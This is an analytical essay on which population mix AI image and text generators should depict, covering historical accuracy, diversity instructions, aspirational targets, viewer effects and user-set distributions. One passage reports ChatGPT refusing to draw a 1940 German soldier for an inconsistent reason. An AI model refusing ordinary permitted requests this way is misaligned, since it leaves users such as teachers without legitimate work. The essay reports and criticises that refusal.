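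A request that names a person leaves almost nothing open about who to show. George Washington's sex, ancestry and age in a given year are on record, so there is no population distribution to match. The same is true of "the Founding Fathers", which is shorthand for a list of names.

When law or custom restricts who can hold a role, it fixes only the attributes that the restriction covers. The Catholic Church excludes women from the papacy but has no rule about ethnicity, so a pope could be Black but not female. All US senators in the 1800s were men, but Mississippi sent two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, to the Senate in the 1870s. Pictures of senators from that period can therefore show Black men, but should do so rarely.

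A request for an ordinary crowd does not specify who each person in it is. A picture of a London market in 1750 could include anyone who might have been there, and the date and place constrain only the mix of people over many pictures.

Test designers can easily define historical groups too narrowly. DivBench assigns a race to "roman legionary" and a gender to "witch", but Rome recruited legionaries in North Africa and Syria, and European courts executed many men for witchcraft. A generator that showed these people could lose marks for accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are one choice among many. *MMDT* (2025) used 46 historical groups that its authors considered exclusively of one race or gender. This avoids many doubtful cases, but it can't measure how well a model handles a mixed crowd.

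### Truthfulness about the past

The value behind this proposal is truthfulness about the past. The argument runs as follows:

1. A picture of a stated time and place gives viewers an impression of who was there.
2. Viewers can't check that impression against their own experience, as they could with a picture of their own street.
3. A false impression of who was there can hide how people treated one another.
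4. Outputs that depict a real past should therefore follow its population.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Law and custom kept women out of the nineteenth-century Senate, and a picture that includes them suggests otherwise. Robertson makes this point about Gemini's images of senators, which erased "a real history of race and gender discrimination". Someone who wants AI to promote equality therefore has a reason to want accurate pictures of unequal societies.

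Zheng and colleagues object to copying the current workforce because past exclusion helped to produce it. That objection has much less force for historical pictures, because they are supposed to show the results of exclusion.

The first premise limits the argument to requests that are seriously about the past. A user who asks for "dinosaurs at the signing of the Declaration of Independence" won't be misled.

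### Surviving pictures and the people who were there

A developer who accepts the argument still has to find out who was there. In *The Presence of Absence*, the historian Lorna Waddington (2026) compares training data to an archive. Western English speakers made most of the decisions about what was worth recording and, much later, what to digitise. The resulting coverage error is especially hard to fix because nobody can go back and survey the people the records missed.

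Evaluations can make this worse by rewarding familiar imagery. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) scores whether a picture reflects a period's "iconic elements", such as its clothing and buildings. But elements often become iconic because later artists repeated them, so a model can score well by copying a cliché. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) found a similar tendency in images of buildings, where generators often over-decorated historical styles, sometimes almost to caricature.

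The American cowboy is a well-studied example of how familiar images can differ from the people who did the work. The Sid Richardson Museum, which holds paintings by Charles Russell and Frederic Remington, notes that the familiar image of the Texas cowboy has been a white man for over a century. Many cowboys were Black, though historians disagree about how many. The table combines estimates collected in Kersting's *Diversity on the Open Range* with figures from BlackPast, an online reference work on African American history.

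| Cowboys counted | Black share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, early 1850s | A majority, mostly enslaved | BlackPast |
| Trail drives from Texas, 1866–95 | One third, including Mexicans | George Saunders, from trail drivers' own accounts |
| Trail crews, 1866–1900 | 25%, plus 12% Mexican | Kenneth Porter, from crew lists |
| Texas, 1880 | 4% | Quintard Taylor, from migration within Texas |
| Texas, 1890 | 3% | BlackPast |
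| The whole West, 1890 | About 2% | BlackPast |

Each kind of source leaves people out. Kersting notes that the census tended to undercount minority workers who moved around, that lists of trail crews omit the men who stayed on the ranch, and that Taylor's method misses Black cowboys who remained in eastern Texas. Porter used only lists that recorded race. If racially mixed crews were more likely to record race, his 25% estimate is too high.

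Undercounting probably can't explain the whole gap between 3% and 25%. BlackPast counts 473 Black cowboys in Texas in 1890, which at 3% implies about 15,300 others. Black cowboys would have made up a quarter only if there were about 5,100 of them, nearly eleven times the recorded number. More likely, the share really fell as white workers entered the trade and Black cowboys left for better-paid jobs, and trail crews differed from ranch hands in racial makeup.

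Popular accounts omit these distinctions. The museum applies the one-quarter figure to the 35,000 men on the Texas trail drives, while Smithsonian Magazine applies it to cowboys in general. *Black Cowboys In the American West*, a review of the historical literature, considers about a quarter probable but says there is not enough data to establish a number and that scholars have repeated earlier estimates too readily. A chatbot that looks up the answer will probably find the same figure many times, but the repetition adds little evidence.

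For "cowboys on a cattle drive from Texas in the 1870s", 25% seems a reasonable target for the share of cowboys shown as Black. At that share, 32% of pictures with four cowboys would include no Black cowboy, compared with 85% if the true share were 4%. For a ranch in Montana in 1890, 25% would be far too high. A model that never shows a Black cowboy is wrong under all of these estimates.

Racial makeup also varied from crew to crew. BlackPast's *African Americans on Western Cattle Drives (1867-1885)* describes a crew of 14 with two Black drovers, a crew of seven with three, and one that was entirely Black. A single picture of an all-white or all-Black crew could therefore be accurate. Each person's role matters too. Black men worked as hands and cooks, but custom almost always kept them from being trail boss, and Kersting found that the rare exceptions led crews of Black and Mexican men.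 A picture of a Black boss giving orders to white cowboys would hide that barrier even if the proportions were right.

### Diversity instructions and accuracy

The Gemini episode led researchers to measure how much diversity instructions reduce accuracy. For *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Wan, Wu and colleagues assembled 756 groups of participants in historical events, 600 to test race and 156 to test sex. GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled each group using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

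DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 then generated images of each group, with and without an instruction such as "from diverse gender / racial groups". Software sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two sexes. The table gives DALL·E 3's results for race, with a figure for each of the two instructions the researchers tried.

| Condition | Groups correctly included or left out | Extra racial groups per picture |
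|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6%, 56.4% | 2.0, 2.2 |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 64.8%, 62.9% | 1.5, 1.6 |
| Instruction and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6%, 69.5% | 1.0, 1.0 |

The accuracy score is lenient. A picture that shows only White people at an event where everyone was Black still scores 71%, because it gets five of the seven groups right. DALL·E 3 scored only 64.9%, so it was making many mistakes before anyone asked for diversity. Stable Diffusion did about as badly, at 63.7%.

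Wan and colleagues also report that the instructions increased the divergence from real diversity by 182% on average. The increases for race were much smaller, at 50% and 63%. The average is high because DALL·E 3 was close to the real proportions on sex without the instructions, so a moderate error with them counted as an increase of about 300%. One set of results for sex is also identical for both models on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

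Giving the model facts about the event more than recovered the lost accuracy on race and brought accuracy on sex back to roughly its original level. The test somewhat favours this method, because the researchers retrieved the facts from Wikipedia in the same way as for the correct answers. Still, the results suggest that a system can vary the people it shows when a request leaves them open, without also varying them when the historical facts determine who they were.

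For DivBench, Friedrich and colleagues generated 100 pictures per prompt with nine image generators. Most generators rarely showed people whom the prompt ruled out, but they also showed little variety when the prompt allowed it. Adobe Firefly showed the most variety, but it also most often showed people whom the prompt ruled out, as Gemini had. The best results came when a language model decided which attributes a prompt left open and rewrote the prompt accordingly. A correction that ignores context does worse. *FairImagen* (2025) reports that two methods for balancing the sexes added women to prompts about historically male roles, though most models' pictures of those roles remained mainly male.

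### Pictures of past centuries

In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) tested how models depict everyday activities in different periods, using prompts like "A person listening to music in the 18th century". They combined 100 activities with ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st and generated ten pictures of each combination with each of three models, for a total of 30,000.

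The models' pictures resembled the media that survive from each period. For the 17th century, 93% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures looked like engravings and 88% of FLUX.1's looked like paintings. Black-and-white photography was the most common style for the 1910s and 1930s in all three models. Some pictures also contained objects from the wrong period, including headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest rates, with suspected anachronisms in 20% of its 19th-century pictures and 25% of its 1930s pictures. These rates are approximate because the automatic detector agreed with human judges 75% of the time.

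The findings about people are less certain because the images were compared with GPT-4o's estimate of a plausible mix. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić checked its estimates of sex and continent against historical statistics for education, agriculture and work, and found an average error of under five percentage points. They had no statistics to check its estimates of race. By GPT-4o's estimates, FLUX.1 showed too many men in most activities, including cooking, but too many women in scenes of education in the 17th and 18th centuries. All three models generally showed too many White people.

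The prompts named a period but no place, so the relevant population was arguably the whole world at that time. Well over half of humanity lived in Asia in the 18th century. If a model shows a European drawing room when prompted for "the 18th century", the error is geographic, and greater accuracy about European history wouldn't fix it.

Tests of newer systems mostly measure related abilities. *AnachroBench* (2026) tests whether models notice modern objects inserted into photographs from 1870 to 1929, but doesn't measure what they generate. Waddington found in April 2026 that ChatGPT refused to draw a German soldier in 1940 but drew one in 1941. The reason it gave was that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology, which makes little sense, since Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. One pair of requests can't show how common such refusals are, but a refusal of this kind avoids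 a false picture by leaving a history teacher with no picture at all.

### Casting, fantasy and outdated pictures

In the musical *Hamilton*, Black and Latino actors play the Founding Fathers. Audiences can tell the actor from the character, so they don't conclude that George Washington was Black. A generated portrait has no actor, so a Black man labelled "George Washington" looks like a mistake. If the user asks for "a theatre company performing a play about George Washington", the picture shows present-day actors in costume, so the relevant population is present-day actors rather than eighteenth-century Virginians. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite research suggesting that users accept diversity more readily when its context is clear, which fits this distinction.

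The television series *Bridgerton* is harder to classify, because its Black aristocrats belong to the story's own version of Regency London. A request for "a ball in London in 1813" names a real place and date, so the historical population is the better default. A request for "a scene from a Regency romance" names a genre whose recent examples include both historical and invented societies, so either is reasonable. A novelist can use an invented society without being untruthful about the past, since readers know what kind of story it is.

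A fantasy kingdom with castles and dragons has no historical population. Such worlds borrow selectively from medieval Europe and add inventions such as dragons, so they don't have to borrow its people. Fantasy heroes have usually been white, but Zheng and colleagues reject past casting as a basis for a target. Consistency within the story is a better constraint. If a village has been cut off for centuries, its people would probably look related, but this doesn't determine what they look like. A system could vary their appearance from one kingdom to the next, much as it could vary the place when a request names none.

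The last case is the reverse of Gemini's mistake. A request for "a doctor" has no date, so most users presumably mean a doctor now, but a model trained on decades of pictures may draw one from the past. If a model learned equally from pictures of OECD doctors in 1990, 2000, 2015 and 2023, about 41% of the doctors it drew would be women, well below the 2023 share, even if the pictures accurately reflected the profession in each of those years. FLUX.1 may have had this problem, since its scenes of work showed too many men even when the prompt specified the 21st century.

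An auditor can look for this by comparing outputs with data from several past years as well as the latest year. If the outputs match 1990 much better than 2023 across many occupations, old training data is a likely cause, and adding "today" to the prompt might help.

But old data can't explain every skew towards a familiar past. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a later Google model than the one behind the 2024 episode. Software classified more than 96% of the people these models drew for neutral prompts as white. The White share of the United States population peaked at about 90%, in the 1930 and 1940 censuses, so the pictures don't match that country in any census year.

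## The population of a fairer world

For requests set in the present, some people prefer an aspirational target, which describes a society fairer than the real one. A census can't supply this target because that society doesn't exist, so whoever proposes it has to say what would make the society fairer. Someone who calls for "more diverse" engineers hasn't yet set a target, because they haven't said how many of the engineers should be women.

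### Three ideals for one job

About 15% of engineers in the United States are women. People who agree that this share is unfairly low can still want very different pictures of engineers.

The simplest ideal is equal numbers, which would make half of engineers women. It rests on parity, the idea that neither sex should dominate a respected job. Rohrbach et al. (2026) used the 50% mark when they audited Google image searches about politics. They found women well below it, though they called the overall evidence of underrepresentation mixed. The rule is easy to apply to sex, but for ethnicity it becomes equal-category weighting, whose results depend on how one divides people into categories. Its supporters also have to say which roles it covers, since most prisoners are men and hardly anyone thinks a fairer picture of prison would be half female.

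Another ideal is whatever mix would result from equal opportunity. Suppose women hold 25% of engineering degrees. If employers only stopped favouring men, about 25% of engineers would eventually be women. If schools and families also stopped steering girls away from physics, the share would probably be higher, but nobody can observe that society. People who think women and men would still prefer different work will predict a lower share than people who don't, so the target depends on a disputed forecast.

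A third ideal gives extra visibility to groups that pictures have long neglected. Its value is repair, so it takes account of the pictures people have already seen. If 15 of the last 100 engineers a viewer saw were women, then 85 of the next 100 must be women to bring the whole record to half. In general, the share needed in the new pictures is

*x* = *t* + (*t* − *p*) × *N*ₒₗ𝒹 / *N*ₙₑ𝓌

where *t* is the desired share over the whole record, *p* is the share in the old pictures, and the two *N*s are the numbers of old and new pictures. With only 50 new pictures the formula gives 120%, so nobody could repair the record that fast. This target also needs an end date, because once the record is even, 85% would unbalance it in the other direction. As with a minimum share, Zheng and colleagues want the details of any corrective rule spelled out, including its objective and the basis for the adjustment.

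### The argument from effects

The main argument for showing the current workforce assumed that people learn about jobs from pictures. Supporters of an aspirational target use the same assumption to reach a different conclusion:

1. Pictures change what viewers believe about who does a job.
2. Those beliefs change choices, such as whom to hire or what to study.
3. AI systems make enough pictures for these changes to matter across a society.
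4. It would be good if the changes made society fairer.
5. AI systems should therefore show the mix that would make society fairer.

The first three premises are factual, and most of the evidence for them comes from experiments with image search engines. Experiments on viewers of generated pictures are rarer. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) includes a hiring experiment with 570 participants, but its subject is beauty, not the share of each sex or ethnic group.

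### What viewers come to believe

Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), asked American crowdworkers what percentage of the people in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people eight pictures of workers in each job, having altered the mix of women and men, and immediately asked again. The analysis used at least 200 pairs of estimates, judging by its reported degrees of freedom, and fitted this equation:

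new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × old estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the pictures

Increasing the share of women in the pictures from 15% to 50% would therefore raise a viewer's estimate by about 2.5 percentage points, though given the margin of error, the true figure could be from 0.8 to 4 points. The participants' first estimates were already fairly accurate, which may have limited how much the pictures changed them.

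Pictures seem to matter more when viewers know nothing about the job. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans pictures of people in four little-known trades, including peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). Women made up 10% of the people pictured for some trades and 50% for others. Participants said a woman was more likely than a man to do the work 31% of the time after the mostly male sets and 58% after the even ones. Each participant saw both kinds of set, so the even ones may have looked unusually female by contrast.

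Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared pictures with text in *Online images amplify gender bias*. 423 people from a nationally representative American sample completed their experiment. One group searched Google for pictures of 22 jobs, another looked for written descriptions in Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All three groups then rated the jobs from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Gender associations were 0.06 stronger in the picture group than in either of the others, or three percentage points if we read the scale as a share of workers.

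The text group's ratings hardly differed from the control group's, so evidence about pictures may not apply to stories. But this experiment doesn't show that stories have no effect, because a news report can easily omit a worker's sex, while a story about an invented engineer usually gives it.

Little is known about how long such changes last. Kay and colleagues measured only immediate reactions, as did Vlasceanu and Amodio. In the 2024 experiment, participants also took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they paired men with science and women with the liberal arts. Three days later, only the picture group still showed more bias than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call their results on this test suggestive because psychologists dispute its reliability. The picture and text groups also did not clearly differ on it.

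A picture can also affect beliefs about age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) describes an experiment with 459 Americans in which people found a picture of a worker and then guessed the average age in that job. Those who picked a woman guessed an age 5.46 years lower than those who picked a man. This gap probably overstates the effect of the pictures, because someone who already thinks of a job as youthful may be more likely to pick a woman. When the researchers compared these guesses with the beliefs of people who had seen no pictures of the jobs, they found that the pictures had widened the age gap by only 0.84 years.

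Viewers react differently to the same pictures. *An Image of Society* (2021) varied the shares of women and people of colour in search results for jobs, then asked participants for their impressions of the job and whether they would feel they belonged in it. Both shares affected the answers, and so did the participants' own sex and ethnicity. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to notice skewed search results. An average over all viewers may therefore miss how pictures affect the people an aspirational target is meant to help.

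### From beliefs to choices

Vlasceanu and Amodio also had participants choose between a male and a female applicant for a job in each trade. Based on their test statistics, participants chose the woman about 39% of the time after seeing the mostly male sets and 64% after the even ones. In a later experiment with 128 people, the share choosing the woman was about 33 percentage points higher after mostly female sets than after mostly male ones.

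In the first experiment, the pictures produced about two thirds of their effect by changing participants' beliefs about who does the job, as the second premise predicts. That estimate is less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the pictures but not the beliefs.

These results also show that the right mix of pictures can differ from the ideal mix of workers. Suppose the ideal is that employers choose women and men equally often. Sets of pictures with equal numbers of women and men led participants to choose women more often. Linear interpolation between the two results suggests that participants would choose equally if about 28% of the people pictured were women. The exact figure means little, since it comes from four obscure trades and one kind of task, but a developer who relies on the argument from effects can't assume that showing 50% women in a job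 will lead to a society where 50% of the workers in that job are women.

Nobody was hired in these experiments, and none of them followed viewers long enough to see what they studied or whom they employed. In the 2025 study by Guilbeault and colleagues, people preferred younger workers for jobs they associated with women. But these people were in the control group and had seen no pictures of the jobs, so the finding doesn't show that pictures changed anyone's preferences. Solène Delecourt, one of the researchers, says in an article by Walsh for the University of California that online misrepresentations "feed directly into the real world". That is a reasonable hypothesis about the labour market, but the experiment didn't test it.

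Vlasceanu and Amodio describe a loop in which an unequal society produces unequal pictures, and those pictures lead people to make choices that keep it unequal. Across 52 countries, they found that Google results for "person" showed more men where gender inequality was greater (a correlation of 0.50). An aspirational target is an attempt to break this loop. How quickly it could do so depends on how far pictures influence careers. Suppose that with each new cohort of engineers, women's share *s* moves a fraction *k* of the way towards their share *m* in the pictures:

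*s*ₙₑₓₜ = *s* + *k*(*m* − *s*)

If *s* starts at 15% and *m* is 50%, women would make up 33% of the tenth cohort with *k* = 0.07, but only 17% with *k* = 0.007. The larger value comes from Kay and colleagues, who measured an effect of 0.070 on people's estimates. Using it here assumes that a change in estimates lasts and turns fully into a change in careers. No experiment supports that assumption, so the true effect could easily be closer to the smaller value or to zero.

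### How many pictures people see

Bianchi and colleagues noted in 2023 that people were already generating millions of images a day, but people also see engineers in films, in advertisements and at work. If a tenth of the engineers a person sees come from AI, raising women's share of those from 15% to 50% raises women's share of all the engineers she sees by 3.5 percentage points. By Kay and colleagues' estimate, that would shift her beliefs by about a quarter of a point. The effect could be larger for a child whose schoolbooks contain mostly generated pictures. It could also build up over time. Cultivation theory, which media researchers developed to study television, predicts that heavy viewers gradually come to see the real world as resembling the one on the screen.

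Nobody knows how often people see the relevant kind of picture. *Perceptions in Pixels* points out that earlier studies of image search relied on hand-picked queries such as "doctor" and "engineer". Audits of image generators often have the same limitation, since they test what "draw an engineer" produces without measuring how many users ask for it.

Users also choose which pictures to use. When Kay and colleagues asked people to pick one picture of a worker for a business presentation, they tended to pick someone of the sex that dominates the job. The odds of picking a given picture were roughly twice as high when 90% of real workers in the job shared the pictured person's sex as when 10% did. Even if a generator offered every user two women and two men, the published pictures of engineers would still be mostly male.

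The evidence gives developers some reason to avoid heavily male sets of pictures, especially for jobs that viewers know little about. It is far too weak to show whether showing 40%, 50% or 85% women would do the most good.

### Absence as a wrong in itself

Another argument for changing the mix is that stereotyping or leaving out a group is a harm in itself, a claim that doesn't depend on any experiment. In a 2017 lecture, "The Trouble with Bias", the researcher Kate Crawford distinguished harms of allocation, such as losing a job or a loan, from representational harms, which concern how a group appears or whether it appears at all. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman had already written in 1978 of the "symbolic annihilation" of women by mass media that ignored, trivialised or condemned them. Bianchi and colleagues hold that stereotyped images matter "inherently" as well as through their effects.

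Suppose a university hangs forty portraits of its scientists in the entrance hall, all of men, although women have worked there for a century. A student could reasonably object even if she were sure that the portraits would change nobody's opinion of women. Her complaint is that the university honoured the men and ignored the women. The philosopher J. L. Austin drew a similar distinction between what people do in saying something and what happens as a result. For example, a remark can insult someone even if that person isn't hurt by it.

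The argument has two premises when applied to AI. The first is that if a widely used system almost never shows a group in respected roles, it treats the group's members as though they don't belong there. The second is that people have a claim against such treatment, whatever viewers end up believing. Kay and colleagues cite a similar point from research on television, that excluding a group can imply its members are "unimportant, inconsequential, and powerless".

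A developer that leaves the pattern in place after an audit has revealed it is making a decision, which answers the objection that an image generator has no intentions and honours nobody. A more difficult objection is that the university ignored actual women, whereas the generator leaves out no particular person. The complaint then has to be that the pattern demeans everyone in the group, which is plausible if the group almost never appears but much less plausible if its share is merely lower than someone would like.

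For this reason, the argument doesn't support an aspirational target over other options. It is an argument against near-total absence and demeaning portrayals, and a developer could avoid near-total absence by following the resident population or by guaranteeing each group a minimum share. It does count against copying the workforce in jobs where a group is almost missing.

### Showing equality that doesn't exist

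Pictures of an equal workplace can mislead viewers about real ones, much as the worker profiles without a pay gap could. In a 2018 study of image search, the Pew Research Center found that 38% of the jobs it examined were at least 80% male or at least 80% female, but only 21% of the searches showed results that one-sided. Someone who relied on those pictures would underestimate how often women and men work in different jobs. People who think engineering is already equal also have less reason to support changes to schools or hiring.

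Supporters of an aspirational target could answer that viewers know the facts and won't be fooled, and Kay and colleagues' participants did know them fairly well. But if pictures barely affect beliefs, an aspirational mix will do little good or harm. The argument from effects and the worry about concealment both assume that pictures change beliefs. When a viewer's estimate of women's share of engineers rises from 15% to 17.5%, supporters can count it as progress, but the estimate has also become less accurate.

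A better answer to the concealment objection is that people can learn what is possible without learning anything false about what is common. A girl who sees many female engineers may conclude that she could become one, without thinking that half of all engineers are women. Testing this would require asking people about belonging or ambition, as *An Image of Society* did, but most of the experiments asked how many women do a job or who is more likely to do it. For now, the objection seems decisive for the factual uses where there is also a case for copying the workforce, but it has little force elsewhere.

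### Whose ideal

A company that matches its outputs to the workforce can point to official statistics, but if it follows an ideal, it is asking users to accept its own view of a just society, though it has no democratic mandate to decide that for them. Those users may live in dozens of countries and disagree about whether women and men should do the same jobs.

The usual reply is that every default has effects, so a company can't avoid choosing. In the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), Sean Munson hoped that search engine designers would consider whether to counter stereotypes. He accepted that they might reach different answers but wanted them to make "conscious choices". He and his colleagues did not say which answer was right.

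This reply shows that a company must choose some target, but it does not justify choosing a contested ideal when a less contested target would do. For sex, a company can match the resident population, which gives almost the same result as equal numbers and requires no theory of what a fair labour market looks like. The lack of a mandate is therefore a bigger problem for extra visibility and for forecasts of what people would freely choose than for matching residents. Whether someone else, such as a government or the user, has a better claim to decide is a separate question.

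### Better numbers, same portrayals

A developer can correct the proportions of women and men shown and still leave stereotypes in place. Kay and colleagues called one version of this the "sexy construction worker problem". Many of the female construction workers in their search results were sexualised caricatures who almost certainly didn't do the job. Across occupations, raters found pictures of whichever sex was the minority in a job less professional and more inappropriate, though the raters' own prejudices may explain part of the difference. Simply ranking more of the women higher in the search results would have shown users more caricatures.

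Generated pictures have similar faults. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports that in an audit of over 15,000 DALL·E 2 pictures, women in female-dominated jobs smiled and tilted their heads down more often than men. When Bianchi and colleagues asked DALL·E for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it showed a visibly disabled person attending one. Participants in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) also recognised stereotypes from lab coats, glasses, laptops and the room behind the person, details that a count of women and men would leave out.

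The problem can be even harder to see in text. In their 2025 study, Guilbeault and colleagues had a version of ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 jobs, using a male name in half of the prompts and a female name in the other half. Despite this balance, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than men applying for the same jobs and had 0.9 years less experience. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to score the résumés, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's. In its summary of the research, Stanford University (2025) adds that researchers criticise AI companies for relying too much on simplistic filters.

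Bad portrayals are a reason to improve the portrayals, not to keep the numbers unequal. But a developer should check how a group appears before showing it more often. If 30% of a system's pictures of female engineers are demeaning, and women's share rises from 15% to 50% while nothing else changes, the number of demeaning pictures of women in every 100 pictures of engineers rises from 4.5 to 15.

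### Overshooting the ideal

Attempts to correct a skew can also go too far. Raza and colleagues tested five image generators with neutral prompts for workers, then added explicit instructions to show diversity. The table gives the share of women before and after the instructions were added.

| Generator | Chief executives | Software engineers | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70% → 100% | 60% → 100% | 30% → 29% |
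| Imagen 4.0 | 50% → 90% | 0% → 90% | 100% → 40% |
| FLUX.1 | 56% → 33% | 0% → 43% | 100% → 100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% → 60% | 0% → 30% | 100% → 100% |
| Grok-2 Image | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Each figure comes from about ten pictures, so the smaller changes may be chance, but the largest are not. If Grok-2 had been equally likely to show a woman or a man after the instructions, it would have produced ten female chief executives in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. In some cases ethnicity changed just as much. Imagen's chief executives were all White before the instructions, and afterwards 89% were Asian and 11% were Black.

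Whether a result overshoots depends on the ideal. A set with 85% women has far too many women for someone who wants equal numbers, but could be right for someone who wants to repair a male-dominated record. The language models that invent almost only female chief executives might also suit the second person for a while. But "show diversity" sets no target share, so a developer who uses that kind of instruction can't tell whether the outputs have reached the goal or passed it. Overshooting is a failure of control, and a developer can reduce it by stating a share and measuring the outputs against it.

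A world with equal numbers of men and women in every job would have many more male nurses, yet three of the five generators still showed only women as nurses after the instructions. Grok-2 seems to have treated diversity as a request for more women even where there were no men. A developer who tested only chief executives and engineers would miss this, so an audit of an aspirational target should include jobs that women dominate.

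## User choice, company defaults and government rules

Someone has to set each target, and a company that doesn't want to can try to leave the decision to its users. It can ask them who to show, offer several versions, leave the attribute out, or let them state the mix they want. Each option works for some requests, but all of them still leave a default for users who don't answer.

### Asking, varying and leaving out

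A chatbot told to "draw a doctor" can ask who the doctor should be. This suits requests where a wrong guess would cause problems, such as a hospital leaflet that will go to print, or a teaching case in which the patient's sex affects the diagnosis. Asking adds a step, which gets longer with each attribute the request leaves open. Few people want to answer questions about sex, ethnicity, age and religion before seeing a birthday card. Asking also fails when another program sends the request, because nobody is there to answer.

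Many users will skip a question about who to show. Suppose 10% of them answer and ask for women half the time, while the default shows 20% women. Women then make up 23% of all the pictures, which is still close to the default. Users who choose "no preference" from a menu also get the default. One question about purpose, such as whether the picture is for a particular place or audience, may be more useful than several about attributes, since the answer often suggests a population.

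A system can instead return several pictures that differ in whatever the request left open. ChatGPT can already generate several images from one prompt in its "thinking mode", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), so a developer could have it plan the set together. This suits someone looking for poster ideas. It uses more computing time and doesn't help much with long stories, because few people want to read four versions.

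The developer still has to decide who appears in the set of pictures. The user then picks one, and Kay and colleagues found that people choosing a picture for a presentation favoured the sex that dominates the job. If an app automatically inserts the first picture into a document, the order of the set determines the default.

Leaving out an attribute such as sex or ethnicity is easiest in text. First-aid instructions or a maths problem about "a driver" need neither, and most readers won't notice. In a novel, the omission soon becomes awkward, and readers may fill in their own assumptions, as they do with the surgeon in the old riddle. Pictures are harder still, since even a pair of hands shows a skin tone. Omission can also hide an imbalance among the characters who are given a sex, as it did in the stories about animals. A developer who relies on omission therefore still needs a default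 for names, pronouns and visible skin.

### Letting the user declare a target

A textbook publisher that needs hundreds of pictures might prefer to state a distribution once and have the system apply it every time. Nizam and Davis built their prompt-rewriting tool for this kind of use. It works in four steps:

1. The user picks a goal, which can be equal shares, the figures for a place such as the United States, worldwide figures, or a distribution of the user's own.
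2. A language model (GPT-4o in the tests) looks for statistics and returns a share for each group, its sources, and a confidence score. For "a doctor", one example has 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% "other", with a confidence of 0.82.
3. The tool writes a prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the pictures among the prompts according to the shares. Out of 50 pictures, the example would yield 27 White doctors, 10 Asian, 3 Black and 10 others.
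4. If the confidence is too low or there are no statistics, the tool switches to equal shares for six skin types, unless the user has specified another fallback.

Dividing pictures by share avoids the chance variation of random draws, but it can leave groups out of small sets. With four pictures, the same rounding always gives two White doctors, one Asian and one other, so no set of four will include a Black doctor. A tool for small sets would need to draw the groups at random or carry the remainders over from one set to the next. The category "other" is also a problem because it covers almost a fifth of the doctors but doesn't specify who an image generator should draw.

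Nizam and Davis tested 30 occupations and six other descriptions, mainly with a version of Stable Diffusion. Without the tool, 69% of the pictures of high-status workers, such as judges, showed people with the second-lightest skin type, and less than 2% showed people with the two darkest types. Among low-status workers, such as janitors, the two darkest types made up over 48%. When the tool gave each ethnic group an equal share, the second-lightest type fell to 27% of high-status workers and the two darkest rose to 30%.

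The researchers measured error as the sum of the squared gaps between the observed and target shares of light, medium and dark skin. This error fell from 0.129 to 0.030 on average. Three other image generators also improved, although the percentage improvements listed for DALL·E 2's separate status groups don't match the raw errors beside them.

Two rival correction methods did worse than no correction, with average errors of 0.378 and 0.335. With one of them, 93% of the low-status workers had dark skin. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions often mention dark skin but rarely mention light skin, so asking for dark skin changes a picture far more than asking for light skin does. If they are right, a developer who writes perfectly balanced prompts can still get unbalanced pictures.

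### Targets in ethnicity, results in skin tone

For occupations, the tool's targets refer to ethnic groups but the error refers to skin tone. Suppose a user asks for equal shares of White, Asian, Black and other people, and the generator delivers exactly that. If the White and Asian people have light skin, the Black people dark skin and the others medium skin, the pictures are 50% light, 25% medium and 25% dark. The error is then

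(0.50 − 0.33)² + (0.25 − 0.33)² + (0.25 − 0.33)² = 0.042

This is worse than the tool's average of 0.030, even though the generator did what the user asked. The occupation results therefore show that the tool moves skin tones in the intended direction, but they do not show that users get the ethnic mix they declare.

The evidence is better for the six other descriptions, where both the target and the measurement use skin type. For prompts about crime, such as "a person suspected of a crime", each of the six skin types came within two percentage points of its 16.7% target share.

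Those prompts also show how much the tool's designers decide. Arrest statistics exist, but Nizam and Davis judged that they reflect policing patterns and other systemic factors, so they used equal skin types. That decision seems sensible, but users didn't make it. Nizam and Davis also used worldwide statistics in their experiments unless they specified otherwise. With those settings, a user who declares nothing gets worldwide figures for some prompts and equal skin types for others, depending on which data the language model finds.

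The tests involved no users, so they don't show how many people would set a target or what they would choose. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that someone could use the tool to exclude a group on purpose.

### Whether models can follow a stated mix

Telling the prompt-expanding language model to make half of the people women is simpler but works badly, because language models are poor at choosing at random.

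*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested whether 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could draw 1,000 numbers from each of 15 statistical distributions. When every number came from a separate request, ten models failed all 15 tests and the other passed one. When models wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single answer, the median model passed 7% of the tests and the best passed 40%. Separate requests are closer to how a product works, because a system answering one user can't see what it drew for another.

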